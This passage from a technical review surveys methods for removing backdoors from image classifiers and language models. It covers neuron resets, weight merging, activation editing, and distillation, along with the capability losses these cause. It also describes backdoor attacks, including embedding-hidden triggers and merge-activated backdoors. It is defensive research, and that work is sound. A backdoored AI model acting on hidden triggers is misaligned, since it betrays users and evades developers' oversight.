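In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 classifiers with four kinds of backdoor, at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. At 10% and above, both methods removed the backdoors. Linear probing brought the ASR below 5% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At 5% and below, both methods failed against three of the four attacks, and at 1% they also failed against the fourth. Higher learning rates helped a little against the Blended attack but lowered accuracy too much.

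To find out why, they plotted the features of classifiers with the Blended backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 10%, triggered images formed a cluster separate from genuine images of the attacker's target class. At 1%, the triggered and genuine images overlapped. With this overlap, the final layer cannot assign triggered images to another class without also misclassifying genuine ones, so the features have to change. Plain fine-tuning can change the features, but changed them too little.

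This may help explain why, in Li and colleagues' experiments, backdoors faded sooner once the poisoning rate passed a certain point.

### Starting from a random final layer

A defender can force the features to change by replacing the final layer with random weights. Min and colleagues did this in two ways. In FT-init, they trained the whole network from the random final layer. In FE-tuning, they froze the random layer and trained only the feature extractor. These are the averages for the four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%:

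| Method | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Linear probing | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| FT-init | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| FE-tuning | 15.1% | 91.8% |

FT-init probably does less because the new final layer can adapt to the old features without much change to the extractor. In FE-tuning, only the extractor can adapt. This lowers accuracy, since the extractor has to work with an untrained final layer. FE-tuning also failed against one attack, which poisons only images with correct labels, leaving an ASR of 65%.

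Feature Shift Tuning, the method that Min and colleagues recommend, tries to get the large change in features without freezing the final layer. It starts from a random final layer, trains all the weights and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\min_{\theta, w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(w; \phi(\theta; x)), y)\big] + \alpha \langle w, w_{ori} \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w \rVert = \lVert w_{ori} \rVert$$

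Here $\theta$ is the weights of the extractor $\phi$, $w$ is the weights of the final layer $f$, and $w_{ori}$ is the poisoned values of $w$. Lowering the inner product $\langle w, w_{ori} \rangle$ pushes the final layer away from its poisoned direction, and the extractor has to learn features that suit the new direction. RoRA's orthogonality penalty serves a similar purpose for a low-rank addition, but it does not reward moving past orthogonality towards the opposite direction.

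The norm constraint is necessary because training could otherwise lower the penalty forever by making $w$ longer. With the length fixed, the inner product depends only on the angle $\psi$ between the two layers:

$$\langle w, w_{ori} \rangle = \lVert w_{ori} \rVert^2 \cos \psi$$

After each step, the algorithm rescales $w$ to the original length. The defender needs no triggered images, because the old final layer stands in for the backdoor features.

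Min and colleagues tested Feature Shift Tuning on a larger set of attacks, at poisoning rates of 5% and below, using 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images for ten epochs. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 0.5% and accuracy was 93.1%. On the same attacks, FE-tuning left an ASR of 11.8% with an accuracy of 91.5%, and FT-init left 43.9% with 93.4%. Feature Shift Tuning also cut the ASR from 83% to 1.4% on one of the attacks, which was built to make triggered and genuine features overlap.

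The penalty mattered less on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where the team used a pretrained transformer. FT-init, which has no penalty, lowered the ASR to 1.9%, and Feature Shift Tuning lowered it to 0.2%. Both methods lowered accuracy from about 85% to 80%. The best penalty strength $\alpha$ was 0.2 on CIFAR-10 but 0.001 on Tiny-ImageNet, so a defender would have to search for it.

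### Resetting only the suspect neurons

Replacing a whole layer also throws away the parts of it that were harmless. Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, try to find the harmful part first. Their method works on the final layer, which has one neuron for each class:

1. Save the weights, then train the network to do worse on a small set of clean images, by following the gradient uphill until accuracy falls to 20%.
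2. Measure how much each final-layer neuron's weights changed, and flag the neurons whose score exceeds a threshold.
3. Restore the saved weights.
4. Give the flagged neurons random weights and set their biases to zero.
5. Train the whole network on clean images, with a penalty that pushes the flagged neurons away from their old directions.

The penalty is

$$\alpha \sum_{i \in S} \frac{w_i \cdot w_i^{ori}}{\lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert w_i^{ori} \rVert}$$

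where $S$ is the set of flagged neurons. Each term is a cosine similarity, which ignores length, so this method doesn't need a norm constraint.

Uphill training can identify backdoor neurons only if it changes them more than others. It did in one CIFAR-10 example with the Blended backdoor, where the neuron for the attacker's target class scored 23.2, above the threshold of 3.5. A neuron for a class the attacker had not targeted also exceeded the threshold, scoring 12.4. Resetting both neurons replaced only 1,026 parameters. The attack success rate was 28% after three epochs of retraining and 0.5% after eight, with accuracy at 90.4%, about three points lower than before.

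Min, Pham and Sun compared the method with Feature Shift Tuning, giving each just 1% of the training images:

| Dataset | Classes | ASR, Feature Shift Tuning | ASR, selective reset | Accuracy change, Feature Shift Tuning | Accuracy change, selective reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11.4% | 1.2% | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 7.4% | 2.5% | −4.4 | +5.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | −18.7 | +2.3 |

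The gains in accuracy are misleading because one attack had badly damaged the classifiers and retraining repaired them. Without that attack, accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls by an average of 0.9 points with the selective reset and 21.7 with Feature Shift Tuning. The gap makes sense because one per cent of CIFAR-100 is 500 images, or five per class, which is very little data for relearning a hundred neurons from random values.

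Nearly all the attacks used a poisoning rate of 10%, however. Plain fine-tuning often works at that rate, so the comparison does not show that a selective reset would succeed at 1%. (Malware classifiers have a related defence: Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, reverse the gradients of suspect neurons instead of resetting them.)

### Quick relearning and distance from the poisoned weights

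A reset can bring the ASR to nearly zero and still leave the classifier able to relearn the backdoor easily. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained repaired image classifiers for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. The ASR returned to roughly 85% in classifiers repaired with Feature Shift Tuning, their earlier method, and to 82% in those repaired with a method that prunes neurons. A classifier that had never had the backdoor did not learn it from the same training.

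Sha and colleagues had also found that repaired classifiers relearn the backdoor quickly, but the later paper reports an exception for exact purification, in which the defender knows the trigger and trains on triggered images with correct labels. Classifiers repaired this way kept a low ASR even after the attempt to revive the backdoor.

To see what was different about them, the team moved in a straight line from the poisoned weights $W_0$ to the repaired weights $W_1$:

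$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

and measured the ASR along the way. With most repair methods, the ASR rose above 20% on the half of the path nearer the poisoned model. With exact purification, it stayed at 2% or below around the midpoint, and rose substantially only when the poisoned model made up more than 80% of the mixture. Min and colleagues conclude that most methods stop as soon as the ASR is low, while the weights are still close to the backdoor. Feature Shift Tuning pushes the final layer a long way from its old values, so distance in one layer is evidently not enough.

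A repaired classifier can be attacked even if nobody retrains it. The team trained a small network to produce faint changes to an image that imitate the effect of relearning. Adding these changes to triggered images raised the ASR by 66 points on average. Building the attack required access to a repaired classifier's weights, but the same changes also worked to some extent on classifiers repaired by other methods, where the ASR averaged 32%. Text does not allow such faint changes, so an attack on a language model would have to take another form.

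Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, uses the path during training. At each step, it takes a point a fixed distance $\rho$ back toward the poisoned model, computes the gradient there and applies it to the current weights:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}\!\left(W + \rho\, \frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W \rVert}\right)$$

The training data includes correctly labeled images with an approximate trigger, which an existing method reconstructs from the poisoned model. Once the current weights no longer show the backdoor, the loss on these images is low and ordinary training would nearly stop. The weights at the point further back still show the backdoor, so the gradient there is larger and keeps pushing the current weights away from their poisoned values.

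In one CIFAR-10 setting, this left an average ASR of 2.2%, which rose to only 4.6% after the attempt to revive the backdoor. Accuracy fell by about two points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ASR rose from 1.6% to 7.5%.

Distance is a plausible reason for the resistance to relearning, but it may not be the only one. Exact purification and Path-Aware Minimization both train on triggered images with correct labels, which might make a backdoor harder to revive regardless of how far the weights move. However, models given ordinary training on the reconstructed triggers resisted relearning less well, so the extra step seems to help.

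Min and colleagues left language models to future work. Reconstructing an unknown trigger is a serious obstacle in these models, but the path measurement is easier to carry over. In rehearsal, a defender can mix the weights of the repaired and poisoned copies in several proportions and measure the ASR of each mixture, without any training. If the backdoor returns when the mixture is still mostly the repaired model, a small amount of further training may also revive it.

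### What a reset would destroy in a language model

The final layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 512 features has 5,130 parameters. The corresponding layer in Llama-3.1-8B has a row of 4,096 weights for each of 128,256 tokens, or about 525 million weights, which is 6.5% of the model. After a random reset, the model would be unable to produce sensible words until it relearned these rows. The pirate training in the study of 15 backdoors used about 10 million tokens, which would supply an average of 78 examples per row. Many rows would get none, because a few common words make up most of any text. The losses on CIFAR-100 with five images per class suggest that the resulting damage could be severe.

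Relearning the layer might not remove the backdoor either. If the defender froze the other layers and trained the new one to reproduce the old model's outputs, a good enough match would recreate the old layer. If they froze the random layer instead, as in FE-tuning, the rest of the model would have to relearn how to produce its outputs through that layer, which would probably take training closer to pretraining than to fine-tuning.

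The embeddings, which turn each input token into a list of numbers, hold another 525 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B. Some models use the same matrix for the embeddings and the final layer, so resetting one resets both. Resetting all the embeddings would leave the later layers unable to process the input. Resetting the embeddings of a few rare words would do much less damage and could remove a backdoor that depends on one of them, but replacing them with random values would also erase what the model had learned about those words.

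Defences that ignore the embeddings can miss a backdoor stored there. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests against EmbedX, an attack that hides its backdoor in the embeddings. One defence changed only LoRA weights and another changed only the model's linear layers, so both missed it. The ASR fell noticeably in one model, but with the second defence the drop may only reflect a general loss of ability.

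Each of the model's 32 blocks has about 218 million weights, so resetting the top four would replace about 870 million, or 11% of the model's weights. The lower blocks would keep what they had learned about language, but the top four help turn that knowledge into an answer and would have to relearn how. Nobody seems to have measured how much clean text the model would need to recover from such a reset, or whether the backdoor would survive in the lower blocks.

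*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* gives some indirect evidence about where a backdoor sits. Its method, NEEDLE, requires the trigger. The defender compares the model's average internal activations with and without the trigger, which gives a direction $b$ of length 1. In the simplest version, they then remove that direction from everything a layer writes:

$$W' = W - b\,b^{\top} W$$

The full method adjusts this edit to preserve the model's refusals of harmful requests.

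In a backdoored 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the trigger's effect on the activations grew stronger from the middle layers onward. Editing layers 12 to 34 cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 3% and reduced capability by 0.2%. Editing layers 1 to 22 eliminated the backdoor but reduced capability by 3.5%. This suggests that resetting only the final layer would not be enough to remove a backdoor, and that changing the early layers does more damage to capability.

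Across six backdoors, NEEDLE left an average attack success rate of 1.7% in Gemma and 5.0% in a Qwen model of similar size, with average capability losses below 1%. After a short run of supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the rate was still 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. The attacker had inserted these backdoors with LoRA, which often makes backdoors easier to remove.

These models also give reason to doubt that the overlap explanation carries over from image classifiers. One backdoor made the model refuse ordinary requests, and its activations were clearly separate from those for genuine refusals of harmful requests. In an image classifier, backdoors with that kind of separation were easy to remove, but here most of the fine-tuning defences left the ASR near 100%. Although their runs may have been too short or too gentle, separate features evidently do not guarantee that a language model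 will forget the backdoor.

### Mixing in clean weights

Resetting weights to their values before the attack does much less damage than resetting them to random ones. It requires a trusted copy of the model that the attacker started from. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, tested this on BERT classifiers, using the official pretrained BERT as the clean copy. They kept a random share of the poisoned weights and replaced the rest:

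$$w_{mix} = m \odot w_{poisoned} + (1-m) \odot w_{clean}$$

Here $m$ contains a random 0 or 1 for each weight, and $\odot$ means multiplying weight by weight. In one experiment, keeping about 20% of the weights worked best. The mixture does its task badly at first, so the defender fine-tunes it on a few clean examples, 64 in the main tests.

A separate step deals with the embeddings. A trigger word appears far more often in the attacker's data than in normal text, so its embedding tends to move further than the word's normal frequency would explain. For each word $i$, the defender computes

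$$\frac{\lVert \delta_i \rVert}{\log \max(f_i, 20)}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change in its embedding since pretraining and $f_i$ is its frequency in normal text. In one example, the trigger word scored 0.44 and all the others scored below 0.1. The method gives the 200 highest-scoring words their pretrained embeddings back.

The results on three sets of reviews, averaged over seven attacks, were:

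| Reviews | ASR, plain fine-tuning | ASR, Fine-mixing | Accuracy before | Accuracy, Fine-mixing | Accuracy, clean BERT trained on the 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% | 17% | 92% | 90% | 76% |
| IMDb | 100% | 18% | 93% | 92% | 69% |
| Amazon | 100% | 12% | 95% | 94% | 83% |

Some of the remaining ASR probably comes from ordinary mistakes, because a classifier with about 90% accuracy would get some triggered reviews wrong even without a backdoor. The defender has reason to keep some of the poisoned weights because starting again from clean BERT with only 64 examples gives a much worse classifier (last column).

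Mixing worked less well on harder tasks. When the model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, one backdoor still had an ASR of 89% after mixing and training on 64 examples, and 38% with 512 examples. In these tests, Zhang and colleagues also accepted a loss of about ten points in accuracy.

Keeping the weights that had changed most since pretraining, instead of a random selection, preserved more of the backdoor. When the attacker tried to hide the change in the trigger's embedding, keeping the most-changed weights left an ASR of 59% on SST-2, compared with 22% for random selection.

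For larger language models, the best evidence comes from Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*. In their scenario, the defender gives a clean pretrained model to an outside service for fine-tuning and gets back one with a backdoor. The defender trains a LoRA on a separate copy of the clean model, using 10% of the training data, and merges the result with the poisoned model. The simplest form of merging is a weighted average:

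$$\theta_{merge} = t\,\theta_{clean} + (1-t)\,\theta_{poisoned}$$

Setting $t$ to 0.5 halves every change that only the attacker's training made. Both models have learned the legitimate task, so averaging should do less damage to the part of the weights used for that task. By default, Chen and colleagues interpolate along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but the plain average scored equally well overall on Llama-2.

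One attack, which needs several trigger words in different parts of the prompt, shows the advantage over plain fine-tuning. The task was to name the emotion in a message:

| Model | ASR before | Plain fine-tuning | Merging alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion | 75% | 23% | 5% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 100% | 96% | 2% |

The advantage over plain fine-tuning depends on the attack. When the attacker had edited the weights directly, plain fine-tuning sometimes did as well as the complete method, which also adds dictionary definitions of keywords to the prompt. In Llama-2, for example, plain fine-tuning eliminated one such backdoor in a film-review task, while the complete method left an attack success rate of 1%.

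Chat models were harder to clean. Against a backdoor that spreads its trigger over several chat turns, the complete method reduced the ASR from 75% to 16% in DeepSeek-R1 and from 38% to 8% in Llama-2. With merging alone, one model's response still explained which cars are easiest to steal.

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects the merge. This attacker trains a clean model and subtracts it from the poisoned one before release, so that merging adds back less than it should. In Llama-2, the complete method then left an ASR of 15% on the emotion task, up from 3% but still far below the original 100%.

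Some merging methods are safer than others. TIES merging keeps only the largest changes from each model and resolves conflicts over their direction. It left the ASR of the multi-turn backdoor at 37%, compared with 11% for a plain average, and in one test it reduced the model's accuracy to 53%. *BadJudge* (2025) uses an equally weighted average to repair language models that grade other models' answers, partly because developers already merge such models to combine skills.

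The main limitation is the need for a clean copy. *BackFlush* (2026) criticizes merging defences for requiring a verified clean model with a compatible design, and for not guaranteeing complete removal. A developer who suspects a fine-tuned version of a well-known model may be able to use the original as the clean copy. This doesn't work if the suspected source is the original developer or poisoned documents in the pretraining data, because the original would contain the same backdoor.

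*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant until someone merges the model with another, so the defender should test the model both before and after merging.

### Noise and distillation against other unwanted behaviour

A defender without a clean copy could damage all the weights a little and then repair the model. The closest test of this concerns unwanted skills, not backdoors. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on English and Korean and then tried to remove their Korean ability.

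They first tested whether correct behaviour is enough. They took a 100-million-parameter model trained on both languages and trained it further to give the same outputs as a model never trained on Korean. The outputs matched almost perfectly, but when they trained both models on Korean text, the one that had previously learned Korean picked it up much faster. They also trained a model with fresh random weights to match the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model never trained on it, which showed that the faster relearning came from the old weights and not the visible behaviour.

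This kind of training, in which one model learns to copy another's outputs, is called distillation. Lee and colleagues used existing methods to suppress a model's Korean, then distilled the model into a fresh network, which relearned the language much more slowly than the suppressed model did.

Distilling into a fresh network costs about as much as training one, so they also tried a partial reset:

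$$\theta_{perturbed} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{suppressed} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialize a network, and $\beta$ sets its scale. An $\alpha$ of 0 leaves the model unchanged, while setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 resets it completely. The team fixed $\beta$ at 0.1, tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, and repaired each damaged model by distillation from the undamaged one. With a larger $\alpha$, repair takes more compute and relearning is slower. Shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked.

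At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, and the repair took 60 to 80% of the computing power that retraining would. If the same share applied to a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the repair would take roughly 9 to 12 trillion tokens, which is far beyond what most developers can manage. Milder damage takes less computing power but also gives less protection against relearning.

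The approach might work for backdoors because ordinary text contains no trigger, so it gives the new network no example of the backdoor to copy. But a partly damaged network still holds a scaled-down version of the poisoned weights, and repairing it might restore the backdoor too. A defender could test this by planting a backdoor in a small model, damaging copies of it to different degrees, repairing them, and counting how many poisoned examples it takes to bring the backdoor back in each.

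## What aggressive training costs in capabilities

High learning rates, strong low-rank additions and resets damage a model's abilities as well as its backdoor. Large training steps disturb features that the model uses for many tasks. Narrow training data and answers from a different model cause further damage. Pirate training in the Llama replication used unusually high learning rates on short chat questions with answers from a Qwen model, so a defender could not tell from a lower maths score alone which of these three to change.

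### Large steps

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 examples of a new task, judging a writer's attitude to a topic. They then gave the model four unrelated tests of science, common sense and arithmetic. These are averages of two runs, with changes in percentage points:

| Learning rate | New task | Other tests, average | Worst single test | Correct answers kept |
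|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | +12.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 97% |
| 0.0000003 | +3.3 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 95% |
| 0.000001 | +10.5 | −2.0 | −9.6 | 90% |
| 0.000003 | +9.7 | −3.0 | −19.6 | 82% |
| 0.00001 | −2.1 | −28.0 | −63.2 | 33% |

At the highest rate, the model also got worse at the new task. The threshold depends on the model. The larger Qwen3-4B learned the same task well at a learning rate of 0.00001 and lost an average of 4.3 points on other tasks.

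The last column gives the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct, which can show damage that doesn't appear in the average. In another run, 3.56% of a model's answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so its accuracy hardly changed. A defender who saves the model's individual answers before removing the backdoor can count these losses.

Lowering the learning rate often reduces performance on the new task only slightly. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. A run with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch scored 1.0 point lower on tool use than a more aggressive run, but 9.3 points higher on a set of nine earlier abilities. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2026) reports that lower rates greatly reduce the loss of general capabilities but do not always eliminate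 it.

Joshi and colleagues found most of the damage in tests where the model has to write something, such as code, a maths solution or a response that follows exact instructions. Scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU were fairly stable.

Capability tests may be the simplest warning sign available. Joshi and colleagues also tracked the training loss and how far the weights moved, but neither distinguished the disastrous runs from the harmless ones. They found that a small set of tests can be enough. When they chose checkpoints using only MMLU, a maths test and a test of refusing harmful prompts, they picked the same ones as when they tested all nine abilities. This was also true on two tasks they had not used to select the three tests.

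Shorter training is not a reliable remedy either, because the worst forgetting began early in the training runs. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a lower learning rate did more harm than a higher one. After one epoch of training on reasoning problems, Qwen3-14B-Base's IFEval score fell from 64% to 54% at a rate of 0.00005, but to 41% at 0.00001. A second epoch at the lower rate barely raised the score. The lower rate may have left the model partway between its old way of answering and the new one, but the published scores can't confirm that.

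### Models with longer pretraining

The same fine-tuning can do more damage to a model that was pretrained for longer. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning each on the same instruction data. The checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but 2 to 3% worse on several tests afterwards, when it scored about the same as a fine-tuned checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

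In experiments on much smaller models, random noise of a fixed size did more harm the longer the models had been pretrained. Higher fine-tuning learning rates made the problem appear after less pretraining. It did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, so it may depend on model size or begin later in larger models.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* attributes forgetting during fine-tuning to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining, not just to the number of pretraining tokens. As the rate falls, the model settles into a region where the loss curves more sharply, so a fine-tuning step of the same size causes more forgetting. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting rose suddenly when the pretraining rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

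Most downloadable models come from the end of such a decay. A defender should therefore be careful with results from unfinished models, such as the Pythia checkpoint from halfway through pretraining that Souly and colleagues poisoned, because a finished model might tolerate less aggressive training. Neither paper tested whether a backdoor in a finished model is also easier to disturb, which would offset some of the loss of capabilities.

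### Narrow data

Some capability losses depend on what the training examples leave out. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning for particular skills lowered scores on general abilities by 33.2 points on average. One model's maths accuracy rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but it stopped following formatting instructions. A response with correct maths still fails if the user also needs it in a particular format.

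The choice of task also affects which abilities change. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on either medical questions or the attitude task, using the same learning rate for both. Its score on arithmetic word problems rose by about six points after the medical training and by about one point after the attitude training.

A model can also fail a test by doing what the training taught it, as the pirate-trained models did when IFEval told them to repeat a phrase exactly. The answer would still be useless to a customer who wanted the exact phrase.

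### Answers from a different model

Off-model SFT means training a model on another model's answers. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* (2026) trained LoRAs for student models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on several teachers' answers to the Alpaca chat questions, then gave each student 200 problems from each of four tests. The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some did much worse on MATH-500 and on olympiad problems. The losses were largest on the hardest problems. Removing the few maths questions from the training data made no difference.

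Qwen models lost ability even when they learned from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so copying weaker teachers does not fully explain the losses. The line fitted across all teacher-student pairs also predicted a substantial loss when teacher and student scored equally well.

Surprising text was not the main cause either. The perplexity of the teacher's answers was only weakly related to the capability loss, and training on lists of three-digit numbers from Llama-8B did much less harm than training on its chat answers, even though the lists had higher perplexity.

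The researchers also considered whether the training just adds noise to the weights. They trained students on an equal mix of their own answers and the teacher's, with a different label in the system prompt for each kind. The students did badly on maths under the teacher's label but normally under their own, which general noise could not explain.

They tentatively concluded that off-model SFT pushes a model into a style of reasoning it uses badly. For example, Qwen models normally lay out their maths with headings and typeset formulas, but they stopped doing so after fine-tuning on Llama-8B's outputs. Qwen's developers had trained it to solve problems in its own style, so it has had little practice in Llama's.

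The best evidence for this is that the ability comes back quickly. A little training on the student's own earlier answers to ordinary chat questions usually restored most of the maths score, even though those answers were unrelated to the tests. Starting a response with some of the original model's text also helped. Models with a separate reasoning mode lost less when the researchers trained only their final answers.

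Some of the capability loss may still be real. With up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, a damaged Qwen model came closer to the original's performance but did not match it. After full fine-tuning, the Qwen students recovered completely, while Llama-70B recovered only partly and did badly under both labels.

When a student learned from pirate answers that it had written itself, it lost little or nothing except on IFEval. The pirate speech therefore probably doesn't lower the maths score, and the other model's way of reasoning is a more likely cause.

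### Protecting abilities can protect the backdoor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a single quantity that predicts forgetting. The best they found was the average KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$ on prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

The divergence between the original and fine-tuned models is zero when they give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes did not consistently predict forgetting.

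Reinforcement learning forgot less than SFT in these experiments because it strengthens answers that the model already gives some of the time. But in a small image classifier, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning when it was trained on the correct labels closest to the model's existing predictions. Joshi and colleagues argue that much of the reported forgetting in SFT comes from poorly chosen settings. On two of three tasks, carefully tuned SFT did about as well as a method that trains on the model's own current answers. On the third, questions from the American bar exam, SFT lost 9.9 points of earlier ability and the other method lost 5.4.

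A defender can measure this divergence on clean prompts without knowing the trigger, so it is a useful gauge of capability loss. It doesn't measure whether the backdoor was removed, because it would be zero both for the untouched backdoored model and for an ideal model that has no backdoor and behaves as before on every clean prompt.

Most advice on preventing forgetting is to change the model's ordinary behaviour less, but clean fine-tuning weakens a backdoor only as a side effect of changing that behaviour. For example, Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest learning rate at which the model still learns the new task, but low rates left the unwanted behaviour in place in the Llama and Qwen removal experiments.

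Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, kept a backdoor at full strength in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. So did FREEZE, a method that holds some of the weights fixed. These are the results after the later training on maths and programming:

| Method | ASR | Sentiment | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
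| Train all weights | 67% | 81% | 46% | 46% |
| Train all weights, with replay | 100% | 88% | 41% | 46% |
| FREEZE | 100% | 95% | 58% | 10% |

FREEZE kept the sentiment skill best and the backdoor completely, but learned almost no programming. However, Cui and colleagues had designed this backdoor to persist by matching its gradient to the sentiment task's, so replaying sentiment data would reinforce it. Their plain backdoors faded despite replay, but they did not repeat those runs without replay, so it might still have slowed the decline.

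Removing a backdoor may not always damage capabilities. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained an alignment behaviour into a model, and later SFT on harmless data erased it while the model's capabilities survived. If recently trained behaviour can be erased this way, a backdoor might be too, but so might any safety training the defender wants to keep.

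### Ways to limit the cost

The defender could avoid the foreign reasoning style by training on answers from a trusted clean version of the suspect model, or from a closely related model. The experiment with self-written pirate answers suggests that this would preserve maths ability, but it did not include a backdoor, so using such answers to remove one is only a proposal. Familiar answers also produce smaller gradients, which could make removal slower. If no clean version exists, the suspect model would have to write the answers, and the attacker may have prepared for that.

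Mixing in general data protects capabilities well. Cho and colleagues had a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B write practice questions and answers for four older tasks, and mixed them into the training on the attitude task. Accuracy on four other tests then rose by 1.1 points instead of falling by 4.3, and the model learned the new task equally well. The benefit was less clear when the number of examples was fixed. Replacing 59 of 256 medical examples with answers from the frozen copy cut the worst loss from 1.6 points to 0.7, but it also cut the gain on medical questions from 1.2 points to 0.5. A defender who replaced examples this way would do less removal training.

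One form of mixing has failed against backdoors. The study of 15 backdoors planted the same set in Qwen3-30B and used training on pirate answers from Llama-3.1-8B as the baseline for removal. In a variant, half the examples had a special tag and the backdoored model's own answers, and the other half had Llama's answers and no tag. The tag was meant to preserve the model's abilities while the untagged half removed the backdoor, but the trade-off between the two was worse than with plain pirate training.

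Lowering the learning rate after an aggressive phase is another option, but so far only the image-classifier experiments have isolated its effect on a backdoored model.

Training for capabilities afterwards has better support. The Llama replication team conjectured that it would recover most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor. The Qwen3-30B experiment tested a similar approach. After off-model SFT, the defender trained briefly on answers that the original backdoored model had written to ordinary prompts without the trigger. This often restored capability with little increase in the backdoor behaviour, and it was the best of the methods compared. Ten steps of 32 examples seemed to be enough, and more steps did not help.

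That result supports the conjecture for one kind of recovery data, one model and attackers who had not planned for this step. An attacker who had could train the model to write poisoned answers. The researchers also worry that a model's answers might pass some of its unwanted behaviour to a model trained on them, even when the text looks harmless, so they suggest repeating a small number of examples many times instead of collecting more. Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems avoids the need for written answers, but it did not consistently restore the damaged students, and those students had no backdoors.

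### Choosing between two checkpoints

Suppose a rehearsal on a planted backdoor produces two candidates. The numbers are invented:

| Model | ASR | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 100% | 70% |
| Checkpoint A | 12% | 66% |
| Checkpoint B | 2% | 56% |

Joshi and colleagues' simplest rule for choosing a checkpoint adds the gain on the new task to the change in earlier abilities. If the fall in ASR counts as the gain, A scores 88 − 4 = 84 and B scores 98 − 14 = 84. They tie because the rule gives a point of ASR the same weight as a point of maths, and any other weighting would favour A or B.

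Their other rule sets a limit on forgetting and picks the option with the largest gain within that limit. Only A qualifies under a 7-point limit, but B has the largest gain under a 15-point limit, so the limit has to be based on the model's intended use.

One way to choose between A and B is to estimate how much harm each kind of failure does. If the product handles 10,000 maths questions a month, B gets about 1,000 more of them wrong than A. If the defender expects five triggered inputs a month, B prevents about half a successful attack a month on average. B is therefore the better choice if one successful attack is worse than 2,000 wrong answers. That is probably true if the attack makes an agent upload passwords, but probably not if it makes a chatbot print an insult.

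An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once against checkpoint A and a 33% chance against checkpoint B. Neither checkpoint would be acceptable if a single success were a disaster.

The defender should try to repair B before rejecting it. Suppose ten steps of recovery training raise its maths score to 65% and its ASR to 3%. B is now within a point of A on maths, a gap smaller than the noise in a 500-question test, and its ASR is a quarter of A's. If the ASR had instead risen back to 30%, the aggressive phase had probably only suppressed the backdoor, and the defender would need a different removal method.

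## How removal training can erode safety behaviour

A checkpoint can pass its maths test, show an attack success rate (ASR) of zero and still have lost much of its safety alignment. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of training, after it has learned language, facts and reasoning. A backdoor inserted by fine-tuning is also learned late. Clean fine-tuning data does little to reinforce either behaviour, so a learning rate high enough to disrupt the backdoor may also disrupt the refusals.

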